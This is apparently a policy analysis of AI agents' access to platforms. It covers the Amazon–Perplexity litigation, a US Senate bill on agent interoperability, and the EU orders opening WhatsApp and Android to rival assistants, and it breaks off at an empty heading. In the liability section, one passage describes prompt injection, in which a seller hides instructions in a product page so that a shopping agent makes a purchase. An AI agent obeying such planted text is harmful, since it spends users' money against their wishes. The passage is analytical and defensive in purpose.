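Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began on 19 November 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity was letting its paying subscribers buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon objected, and says Perplexity agreed to stop until they settled terms, then broke the agreement. Perplexity's later product, Comet, is a web browser with an assistant that can click through a shop's pages as a person would.

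In August 2025 Amazon used its robots.txt file to tell agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay off its site, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. The file is a list of instructions that visiting software can ignore. On 31 October Amazon wrote to Perplexity, accusing it of concealing its agent's activity in the store and inviting AI companies that worked openly to discuss terms (Amazon, 2025). Four days later Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging computer fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

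Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, a court barred Perplexity's Comet from buying on Amazon while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later, before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

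On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), no court had previously decided whether an agent that helps a user navigate a website "accesses" it under the Act. The judges reasoned that the Act applies to a person who gains access, and that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user had visited Amazon from their own computer. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges feared Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent.

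The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested, because the judges limited it to the word "access" and the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. An agent that runs on its maker's servers might get a different answer, because the maker itself would then be visiting the online store. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does for its users.

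Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened site owners' ability to set terms for agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September Amazon followed the footnote's suggestion and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity based on contract law. It also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the shop got a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking terms the customers had agreed to, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

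Perplexity's victory did not guarantee agents access to the shop, because the site owner can still detect and block them, and customers have agreed not to send them.

Amazon's reasons are partly about security. It told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage and that Muse cannot see them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. That objection is commercial, since an agent like Comet does not look at the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to promote. Amazon has its own agents too, a shopping assistant called Rufus and a feature called Buy For Me, which it began testing as a way to buy from other companies' websites inside Amazon's app. Amazon's spokesperson said that third-party applications that buy on customers' behalf should "respect service provider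 decisions about whether or not to participate", a principle that would also apply to Buy For Me.

### Where the bottleneck lies

An assistant that cannot use Amazon is less attractive, but its user can still order from another shop, which weakens the claim that Amazon's shop is a bottleneck. A bank account is different because only the user's own bank can show the balance or make a payment from the account, however many other banks there are.

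The telephone system had the same feature. Anyone calling a person had to go through that person's telephone company, so even small new American phone companies could collect fees on calls to the internet providers they served. For agents, the bottleneck is the individual account, which holds the user's money, messages, bookings and order history. The user could close the account and open another, but would not do that just to try a new assistant.

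A small bank can be as much of a bottleneck for its customers as a large one. A size threshold spares small companies the expense of building an interface, but it does not identify where entrants are stuck.

### The AI AGENT Act

American antitrust law offers entrants little help here, since the Supreme Court held in *Trinko* that antitrust law rarely requires a company to deal with its competitors. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of a statute on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July as part of the package his office describes in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026).

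The bill has four main parts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced version. Users could delegate their access to an agent. Platforms would have to provide interfaces that agents can use. Agents would owe duties to their users, and agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026) sets out the details of fees, deadlines and appeals.

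A right of delegation would let users appoint one or more "custodial user agents" to handle their purchases, posts, messages and account settings on the same terms as the users themselves. An agent would have no more rights than its user.

The June draft's access requirement covered any consumer communications, shopping or information service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A shop that exceeded 50 million customers only in December would be covered for the following twelve months. The definition includes banking and AI services, so a large enough AI assistant would have to admit its rivals' agents. Most banks and a local dentist's booking system would not be covered.

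The bill would require platforms to maintain an interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform that connects its own agent would have to offer competing agents a "functionally equivalent" version. The duty applies to this separate interface, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not deal with agents that control a user's browser, as Comet does.

The draft would require a provider to register before its agents used the interface, but would let it do so by vouching for itself. The FTC or an independent certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft counts people who run an agent purely for themselves as providers, so hobbyists would have to register too. Certification would create a presumption that the agent complies with the law. A certifier could not take most of its income from any single platform or agent company, but it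 could take all of it from three platforms in equal shares.

An agent would have to protect the user's data, act with ordinary care and keep records of what it did. It could not favour its maker at the user's expense or use the data for advertising. It would need the user's express permission to hand work to another company's agent, which is the purpose of A2A, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. Users could not waive these protections.

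If this had been law in September, Amazon would have had to admit Muse once it was registered. Registration and a verifiable request would have resolved its complaint that Muse does not identify itself. Amazon's complaint about personalised pages would not have justified a refusal, because lost sales promotion is not one of the permitted grounds.

### What a platform could charge

The June draft let a platform set a reasonable volume of requests and charge agents that exceeded it. The fee had to be proportionate to the "cost, complexity, and risk" of providing access, and an agent's provider could ask the FTC to review it.

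This wording would probably exclude the loss that matters most to a shop, which is revenue from advertising that agents do not see. The next table uses invented figures to compare a fee that covers only the cost of handling an agent's requests with one that also makes up for 40 cents of lost advertising revenue.

| Per order | Fee at cost | Fee at cost plus lost advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider's income from its subscribers | $0.80 | $0.80 |
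| Provider's own costs | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Fee to the shop | $0.02 | $0.42 |
| Provider's profit or loss | $0.28 profit | $0.12 loss |

The second column applies the efficient component pricing rule, which the FCC rejected for telephone loops because it would have preserved the incumbent's monopoly profit. The same objection applies if a shop earns its advertising income because sellers have no alternative. The objection is weaker if that income pays for things customers value, such as low prices or free returns.

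The effect on investment depends on how many people use agents. If agents place 5 percent of orders, the shop in this example loses an average of 2 cents an order and still earns its margin or commission on each sale. At 50 percent, it loses 20 cents an order and would have to raise prices or commissions. But unlike a cloud company that must rent out scarce chips, the shop doesn't give up capacity it needs for other customers. A fee set at cost looks safe for now, with a review once agents account for a large share of sales.

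### Refusals and evasion

Several of the draft's clauses answer tactics that telephone companies used, whether or not the drafters had those cases in mind.

| What happened in telephony | Clause in the June draft | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T's 1913 offer added a ten-cent surcharge to each call | Fees in proportion to cost, complexity and risk, with FTC review | "Risk" is hard to measure |
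| AT&T banned harmless attachments along with harmful ones | Security standards only as far as a threat makes them necessary; reasons for each refusal to the provider and the FTC | The platform writes the standards |
| Verizon left rivals' orders unfilled | An interface equivalent to the one the platform's own agent uses | Outsiders cannot see what data the platform's own agent gets |
| Incumbents could disconnect a working line and charge a rival to reconnect it | A ban on changes to an interface or its terms that unreasonably undermine access; advance notice of changes | The FTC has to tell sabotage from redesign |
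| Entrants lacked a working way to place orders | Full documentation within 120 days of enactment | NIST has 180 days to identify the technical standards |

The ban on undermining changes covers a change's "substantial effect" as well as its purpose, so the FTC would not need to prove motive. That is an advantage over the antitrust cases, which involved years of argument about motive.

The June draft is weakest on security. Each platform would write its own security standards, as AT&T once did for attached equipment, and file them with the FTC, which would publish them. Publication would help agent developers compare platforms' requirements, but every platform could still set a different standard, and a small firm would have to meet each one. It would be better for NIST to write one standard and for platforms to justify anything stricter.

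A platform could also shut out an agent if its provider had not registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if its user had withdrawn consent. If a platform refused an agent on security grounds, the provider would have 14 days to fix the problem, and the platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The draft put the 14-day figure in brackets as provisional. A firm that updated its agent every month and met a new objection each time could be locked out for close to half the year.

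The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or if the platform's own information did not support it. The draft set no deadline for a decision, and a firm whose agent cannot reach the main shops for six months may go out of business before it can win its appeal.

The penalties could far exceed the $13 million that Verizon paid for its unfilled orders. In setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so a refusal that locked out the agents of 100,000 people would count as 100,000 violations.

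### Checking access from outside

The standard "on the same terms as a user" gives inspectors a benchmark that telephone regulators never had, because anyone with an account can see what a shop offers a person. An inspector could have a person and an agent try to buy the same 100 products at the same time, then compare prices, stock, delivery dates and the number of failed payments.

Personalised results are harder to compare, because two people may see different prices or rankings for good reasons. The inspector also cannot use this method to check whether other agents are treated the same as the platform's own, because an agent like Amazon's Rufus may draw on years of purchase records that no customer sees on a screen. The remedy, as with BT's retail business, would be to make the platform's agent use the same interface as other agents.

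### Moving an assistant's memory

An assistant that someone has used for a year has collected notes about them, such as that they are vegetarian, prefer aisle seats and want invoices sent to a particular accountant. A new competitor's assistant has none of these notes, so it will be annoying to use for the first few weeks. The longer people use one assistant, the harder this memory makes it to switch.

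The EU right to data portability covers what the user typed. It is less useful for obtaining the conclusions the company drew from the conversations, which may be the most valuable part of the AI's memory.

The AI AGENT Act could indirectly help make an assistant's memory portable. The June draft counted AI services as online platforms, so users of an assistant with more than 50 million American customers could send a rival's agent into their account to collect whatever they could see there themselves. The agent could not collect notes that the platform hid from users. A drafter who wanted memory to be portable would therefore first have to require platforms to show it to users.

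Plain-language notes are easy to transfer between assistants because any model can read them. Some systems store memories as embeddings, long lists of numbers that one model uses to judge which notes are relevant. Another model cannot use those numbers, but it can compute its own from the original text. Permissions do not transfer, so a user who switches assistants has to sign in to each connected service again. Users should have to do this because each company needs to know which agent it is dealing with.

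For now, memory is a mild obstacle to switching assistants. A user can ask the old assistant to write out what it knows and paste the answer into the new one. This becomes less practical as the notes grow from a page to thousands of entries, some about other people's health or money.

### Getting in without a mandate

Some people who want open markets think that open protocols will create them on their own. They argue that if every assistant can reach the same MCP servers, a new developer can match an established one's connections in days, so those connections give no lasting advantage. The argument is sound for the many companies that want agents to reach them, such as restaurants, which gain from any agent that brings a booking.

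Voluntary adoption of open agent protocols does not work for services that compete with the agent's maker or depend on advertising, and a service's owner can drop an open protocol after using it to grow. Google's chat service once exchanged messages with other companies' services through an open protocol called XMPP. In 2013 Google replaced that service with Hangouts, which did not exchange messages with them. XMPP remained open, but people using it on other services could no longer message Google's users.

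The 2025 paper *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* argues that agents make connecting to a closed service cheap and practically unavoidable, whether or not the owner cooperates, because they can read pages made for people and translate between data formats. The Comet browser is a working example, and such agents have become much more capable since the paper appeared.

Three things weaken the argument. Service owners can detect agents, as Amazon did with Muse, and an entrant has no legal right to keep its agent there. Reading screens also costs more. If an order takes 30 pages of 3,000 tokens each, at $2.50 per million tokens, the model costs about 22 cents, while a few MCP calls totalling 2,000 tokens cost half a cent. Finally, an agent signed in as the user can do everything the user can, whereas an access token can limit it to, say, orders under $50. A company that closes its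 official interface therefore pushes agents towards the riskier method.

Entrants still gain some bargaining power from the possibility of accessing a service without permission. Amazon has more reason to agree terms with Perplexity if it would otherwise have to keep blocking Perplexity's agent.

### Is it too early to legislate?

The case for waiting is that the protocols are young, the market is changing quickly, and a statute could lock in arrangements that engineers would soon have improved. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes the June draft as portability and interoperability rules for agents, and notes that some of what those rules depend on, including privacy and security protections, was not yet in place.

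Liability is the clearest gap in the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's maker bears the loss. It also leaves liability unsettled when a seller hides instructions in a product page to trick the agent into buying, an attack known as prompt injection. A platform that has to admit agents, and may also have to refund their mistakes, will look hard for reasons to refuse them. Congress should settle liability in the same law.

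The worry about freezing the technology is less convincing. The June draft asks NIST to identify existing open protocols and to develop standards only where there are none, rather than writing MCP or any other format into law, and NIST can update its choices. The part that would bind platforms is the duty to admit agents, which does not go out of date when the format changes. Waiting also has a downside, because platforms are settling the question now through their terms of service, and users will choose assistants according to which ones the big platforms let in.

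The Autorité de la concurrence preferred to rely on existing law and non-binding guidance. That is a more reasonable choice in Europe than in the United States, because European competition law gives entrants more protection against a margin squeeze. But the European telecom cases took years, and a small agent company could fail before its case was decided.

S. 5051 went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Warner would have to introduce it again. A new version could correct the order of the deadlines, so that NIST's standards are due before the platforms' documentation, and give the FTC a fixed number of days to decide an appeal.

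## Phones and messaging apps: Android and WhatsApp

An assistant that can access its user's accounts still needs a way to reach the user. People mostly use assistants on a phone, either through its buttons and microphone or inside an app they already have open. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival assistants, and in July it ordered Google to do the same with Android.

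### Why the entry point matters when models are plentiful

The thirty-person firm can switch the model behind its assistant, but it has to reach customers on the phones they already own. Most people chose their phone for reasons other than its assistant, paid hundreds of dollars for it and would not replace it to try a new one.

Suppose the firm's assistant and Google's Gemini answer equally well. An Android user can ask Gemini something by saying "Hey Google", but has to pick up the phone, unlock it, and find and open the app to ask the firm's assistant. That takes perhaps six seconds longer. Someone who makes 15 small requests a day saves 90 seconds by using Gemini, and someone who is driving may have no safe way to use the firm's assistant.

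The operating system also determines which data an assistant can read and which actions it can take. If a user's partner texts to ask for a flight number, Google's software can find it in the user's email and show it before the user asks. A rival firm's assistant, however good its model, has access to neither the text nor the email, so the user has to copy both into it, and by then has found the flight number anyway.

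A messaging app, by contrast, is a bottleneck because people use the one their friends and family use, just as telephone customers once joined the network that reached the people they wanted to call. An assistant on WhatsApp appears as another contact, so users don't have to install anything. OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025) reports that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT that way.

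*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes that these entry points hold newcomers back. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have grown so fast if the big platforms could easily extend their power into AI. It also warns that rules imposed before the market settles could discourage innovation. The argument from growth is strong for chatbots, since people will install an app to ask a long question. It is weaker for assistants that act across a phone, because even a very popular app cannot operate other apps unless the operating system lets it.

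### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API. A travel agency might use it to confirm bookings and answer customers' questions. Until October 2025 Meta's terms set no limits on AI assistants, so ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and smaller services such as Luzia and Poke used the API too.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude companies whose main offering was a general-purpose AI assistant. A travel agency, for example, could still use AI to answer its customers, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. After that date, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

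Italy's competition authority acted first, imposing interim measures in December 2025, the business news site Verdict reported. Brazil's authority followed in January with fines of 250,000 reais a day. The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation on 4 December after complaints from Poke's developer, a Spanish rival and the French start-up Agentik. On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, its formal list of charges, and warned that it might intervene before the case ended.

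On 4 March Meta lifted the ban and offered rivals access for a fee. The Commission replied on 15 April that the fee seemed to have the same effect as the ban. In May Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore its old terms.

### How a fee can work like a ban

Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors", but she gave no figures (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). An example with invented numbers shows how a fee that most businesses would barely notice could keep an AI assistant out of WhatsApp.

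Suppose WhatsApp charges five cents for each message that a business sends. A travel agency sends a customer six messages a month. An assistant that answers ten questions a day sends a user 300. If one in ten of its users pays $20 a month, revenue averages $2.00 a user, and running the model costs $0.90 a user.

| Per customer per month | Travel agency | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 6 | 300 |
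| Income less running costs | $4.00 | $1.10 |
| Fee at five cents a message | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| Profit or loss | $3.70 profit | $13.90 loss |

The rival assistant loses money at any fee above about a third of a cent. Meta AI does not have this problem, because a fee that Meta charged itself would stay inside the company. This is the margin squeeze of the European telecom cases, except that Meta gives its assistant away, so the retail price a rival has to match is zero.

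OpenAI's behaviour supports the Commission's view. It kept ChatGPT off WhatsApp during the three months when it could have paid to return, and brought it back five weeks after the Commission ordered free access. But OpenAI may also have stayed away because it expected that order, and the one-month offer in May gave little reason to rebuild a service.

### The interim order

To act before finishing its investigation, the Commission had to show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. It had then closed an interface that it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. The risk was urgent because small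 assistants could still challenge large ones.

Meta had five working days to restore access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its yearly turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. Ribera, the competition chief, stressed in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order only required Meta to "go back to what they were doing".

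The Commission has used this power only once before under current law. In 2019 it ordered the chip maker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms to six customers, and Broadcom settled about a year later. In an earlier case, in 2001, the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but the EU's court suspended them within months because it doubted the legal reasoning. The Commission later withdrew them, according to the law firm Steptoe.

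Steptoe also explains why Meta's earlier openness counts against it. A dominant company that has never opened a facility usually has to share it only if rivals cannot compete without it. The Commission can more easily find an abuse when a company withdraws access it once gave. American antitrust law makes a similar distinction, since the exception that *Trinko* preserved involved a company that ended a voluntary arrangement. The distinction protects firms that built their products under Meta's terms, but it also gives platform owners a reason not to open an interface.

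The Commission relied on general competition law because no duty in the DMA applied. The DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service.

### Meta's reply and the return of ChatGPT

Meta said that the Commission had let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The order does treat OpenAI and start-ups the same. But it restored free "service messages", WhatsApp's term for replies to users who have written first, and an assistant mostly sends replies. Other businesses pay mainly for the messages they start, such as advertisements.

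The Commission published the full decision in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The technical argument is the most likely to matter later, because an assistant sends far more messages than a shop and Meta bears the cost of carrying them. A final decision could allow a fee that covers only this cost.

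ChatGPT has been back on WhatsApp since 13 July, but only for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. L'Informaticien's *ChatGPT de nouveau disponible sur WhatsApp dans l’UE* reports that eligibility depends on the country code of the user's WhatsApp number. People can use ChatGPT there without an account, or link one to bring over their earlier conversations.

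Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. Ferrari and Hirst (2026) noted in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* that the appeal will test a power the Commission rarely uses. Steptoe expects the main case to depend on whether assistants need the WhatsApp interface or merely benefit from it.

### Article 6(7) and the Android order

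Article 6(7) of the DMA covers gatekeepers' operating systems, namely Google's Android, Apple's iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft's Windows. Each gatekeeper must give other companies free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that its own services use. It may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity if it justifies them.

The article does not specify what this means for an AI assistant. The Commission opened proceedings on 27 January 2026 to settle the question for Android, published draft measures on 27 April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. About 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google had kept many of the most useful functions on those devices almost entirely for Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

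The decision covers 11 features in four groups. Google may demand a certificate before it opens five of them.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant gains | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Opens over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword detection | Opens when the user says its wake word, even with the screen off | No |
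| Context | Centralised access to apps' data on the device | Looks up information that other apps have agreed to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offers help unasked, using the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receives live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Has another app do a task that the app offers, such as sending a message | Yes |
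| Actions | Screen automation | Works through another app's screens in the background | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Changes settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Uses models already on the phone, such as Google's Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Installs and runs its own models on the phone | No |
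| Resources | Background execution | Keeps working while the user does something else | No |

The groups follow the course of a request. A user who is cooking might say the assistant's wake word and ask it to order the usual from the Thai restaurant and tell Sam that dinner is at seven. The assistant needs invocation to hear the request, context to find out what "the usual" is, and actions to fill in the delivery app's order and send the message. It also needs resources to do this while the phone lies on the counter. If Google withheld any of these four, the user would have to finish the job by hand.

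### How the features work

**Invocation.** A phone would drain its battery if its main processor listened for a wake word all day, so a small low-power chip, the digital signal processor, listens for one sound pattern. A match triggers a second check. Rivals will be able to load their own sound patterns, but the chip has little memory, so a phone can listen for only a limited number of wake words at once. *All for One, and One for None*, Alba Ribera Martínez's legal commentary for Wolters Kluwer, points out that the April draft set no minimum number of wake words and let Google cite the memory limit.

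Android's AppSearch is a searchable on-device store of data that apps choose to share, such as a booking from a travel app. According to Ribera Martínez, only the default assistant can search the store, and on many phones that is becoming Gemini. Under the order, any assistant with the user's consent and the necessary certificate can search it.

**Actions.** Android's App Functions work much like the Model Context Protocol, but between apps on the same phone. The order covers some of Google's own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and YouTube. If an app offers no App Functions, the assistant can use screen automation instead, opening the app in a separate virtual window and tapping through it as a person would.

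Running a model on the phone is faster than sending a request to a data centre, works without a connection and keeps the data on the device. The order gives rivals the same access to the phone's built-in models as Google's services have, and lets them supply their own. It does not cover the remote servers that do most of the processing for demanding requests, so Google keeps whatever advantage its data centres give it.

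Ribera Martínez counts 12 features, while the Commission counts 11. The draft had 13, including access to Google's own apps. She treats that feature as kept under another name, whereas the Commission's list includes it under structured on-device integration.

### Free access and the deadlines

Google may not charge for any of the features. It must also make them work on other manufacturers' Android phones, without passing the work on to those companies. It may not reserve a feature for the default assistant, hide it in awkward settings or add extra steps for rivals' users. It must supply full documentation and let developers test before launch. If Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

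Google must release ten of the features and most of the eleventh with Android 18, and no later than 1 August 2027. It can delay the rest of the eleventh, the ability to listen for several assistants' wake words at once, until Android 19 or 1 August 2028, whichever comes first. The April draft had set most deadlines for January 2027. The best model changes every few months, so the market will look quite different by the time these features reach users.

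### Certificates for five features

The Commission accepts that some of the features are sensitive, because an assistant that can read other apps' data and operate them could do a lot of damage. Google may therefore set privacy, security and integrity conditions, but not commercial ones, for the five features marked in the table.

Google has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027, consult other companies and the Commission on them, and publish final terms by 1 May. Applications open that day, and each must be assessed within four weeks. A firm that applied at once would have its answer about two months before the August deadline for the features.

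Independent certifiers will examine assistants alongside Google. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), also by Ribera Martínez, Google approves those certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. To be certified, an assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it act on what the user wants, and must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have procedures for testing its own systems.

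Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause users serious and immediate harm. The decision does not specify how strong the evidence must be. Ribera Martínez compares this power to the one Google already uses to disable harmful apps remotely, which has a record of disabling harmless ones too.

The division between the two kinds of feature is odd in places. An assistant needs a certificate to dim the screen or turn off Bluetooth, but only the user's consent to receive a live stream from the microphone and camera.

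### Does the scheme put Google back in charge?

The five features include most of what distinguishes an assistant from a chatbot. Ribera Martínez argues that a rival cannot match Gemini on the features that matter until Google, or a certifier Google has approved, grants it access. AT&T was in a similar position in 1969, when its customers needed a device from AT&T to use a competitor's equipment.

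She also finds the scheme hard to reconcile with the Commission's March 2025 decision against Apple, which applied the same article to iPhone features for connected devices such as headphones and watches. The Commission wrote that it "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper" to choose who benefits. It ruled that a gatekeeper cannot refuse outsiders for being outsiders who might not be trustworthy, because nobody else can verify that judgement. It also noted that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but had settled on system integrity alone. The Android criteria about a developer's policies and alertness come close to a test of whether Google trusts the developer.

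Ribera Martínez thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than headphones. That seems a good reason to treat them differently, since an agent can spend its user's money. The weakness is who runs the scheme. The Commission's safeguards require that conditions be objective and non-discriminatory, that independent certifiers take part and that users always choose which assistants get access. Those rules would stop Google from demanding a share of a rival's revenue. They would help less with a vague term like "adequately hardened", on which two honest examiners could disagree.

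Two changes would help without removing the checks. The Commission, rather than Google, could appoint the certifiers and the appeal body. Gemini could also be required to pass the same examination, just as telephone companies had to register their own equipment under Part 68. Any standard Google set too high would then burden its own product too.

### Required outcomes and published interfaces

The April draft told Google to "create an API or open existing APIs" through which rivals could load their wake words. The final decision in July instead requires Google to give rivals "the ability to enrol a sound model". Google must still document relevant interfaces, but it can now choose how to meet the requirements for invocation and actions.

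Ribera Martínez considers this a loss. Anyone can test a published interface by calling it and comparing the result with its documentation. But to check a required outcome, the Commission has to establish whether a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini.

Even with full access to a phone, it is difficult to tell why an outside firm's assistant is slower than Google's. Suppose the firm's assistant responds to its wake word in 0.9 seconds and Gemini responds in 0.5. Google may have given the firm's software a lower priority, or the firm's sound pattern for the wake word may simply be worse. When several programs compete for the same chip, those with lower priority slow down far more, so a small difference in Google's settings could produce a large difference for users. A tester could find out by running Google's own sound pattern through the route that outsiders use. If the phone still took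 0.9 seconds, the route would be the cause. Google would have to hand over the pattern for this test, and only the Commission could make it do so.

The Apple decision set delay and data speed figures for at least one feature, a direct Wi-Fi link between devices. Nobody has an equally simple measure of how well an assistant understands what is on a screen.

The Commission responds that it deliberately left the technical design to Google and will check the results. Google must report regularly on its progress over the next two years. This approach has some merit, because an interface named in a 2026 decision might be obsolete by Android 19. Requiring Google to publish whatever interface it chooses, and testing the outcome, would give outsiders something to check without prescribing the design.

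The public will see less of the process than the draft proposed. The draft required Google to prepare a public version of every progress report. The final decision requires one automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks. Ribera Martínez borrows a distinction from political science between police patrols, in which the regulator looks for violations, and fire alarms, in which the people affected report them. A small developer can hardly report a problem with a feature if it cannot read how Google is building it.

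### Google's appeal

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it was appealing against both July decisions. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the Android measures would "weaken vital security protections", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also says that Android is already open and interoperable.

Android is open in that users can install any assistant they like, but the Commission's complaint concerns what the assistant can do once installed. Whether the security objection is sound depends on how the features could be misused, not on whether rivals need them. Google has to keep preparing for the deadlines during the appeal unless the court suspends the decision, as it did for IMS Health.

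### Restoring access and creating it

| | WhatsApp order | Android order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General competition law | DMA, Article 6(7) |
| What the company has to do | Return to its terms of before 15 October 2025 | Give rivals what its own services get, across 11 features |
| Time allowed | Five working days | Until August 2027, and August 2028 for one function |
| Yardstick | A fixed set of old terms | Google's own services as they change |
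| Price | Free, as before | Free |
| If the company disobeys | Fines and daily penalties | A separate non-compliance case |

The WhatsApp order is easy to specify and check. Meta had already built the interface, its old terms were in writing, and anyone with a European number can message ChatGPT to see whether it answers. The order came just under eight months after the ban, which is fast compared with the telephone cases.

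However, the fixed benchmark will become outdated. While the case was running, Meta added new functions to WhatsApp, including a private mode for Meta AI and an AI agent that businesses can use for customer service. A rival's right to the October 2025 terms does not cover anything Meta has introduced since then. The Android order avoids this problem by tying rivals' access to whatever Google's services have at the time, but this makes compliance much harder to inspect.

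### How lasting are the two bottlenecks?

Android's bottleneck is more durable than WhatsApp's. A developer can build a better assistant, but only Google can let that assistant use the low-power chip or operate other apps. Phone users rarely switch operating systems, and a rival system would need years to attract apps and manufacturers. Ribera Martínez notes that OpenAI plans its own phone. If that phone succeeded, it would give one large company a way around Android but wouldn't help a thirty-person firm.

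WhatsApp is less clearly essential to rivals. OpenAI told its users to move to its own app and website, and ChatGPT survived half a year off WhatsApp. It has since joined other messaging apps, Kakao in South Korea and Viber elsewhere. Losing WhatsApp would hurt a small, little-known assistant more, because people have fewer other ways to find it. The evidence that WhatsApp is a bottleneck is therefore strongest for small companies, which are least able to prove it in a long case.

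### What a price of zero does to investment

Neither order takes scarce equipment from its owner, whereas a duty to rent out AI chips would. Another assistant on a phone uses the user's battery and processor. Extra WhatsApp messages cost Meta something, but it chose to carry them free for years.

The harder question is whether Google will keep developing features it must share on the first day. Suppose a new feature costs $50 million. It brings Google $70 million by making Android phones more attractive, whichever assistant people use, and another $40 million if only Gemini has it. Google still builds the feature under the order, because $70 million covers the cost. If the two amounts were $30 million and $80 million, Google would not build it. Outsiders cannot see this split, and it probably varies from feature to feature.

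Google could also comply with the Android order by launching a feature only outside Europe, because the order requires it to give rivals a feature when its own services get it.

### Ways around the orders

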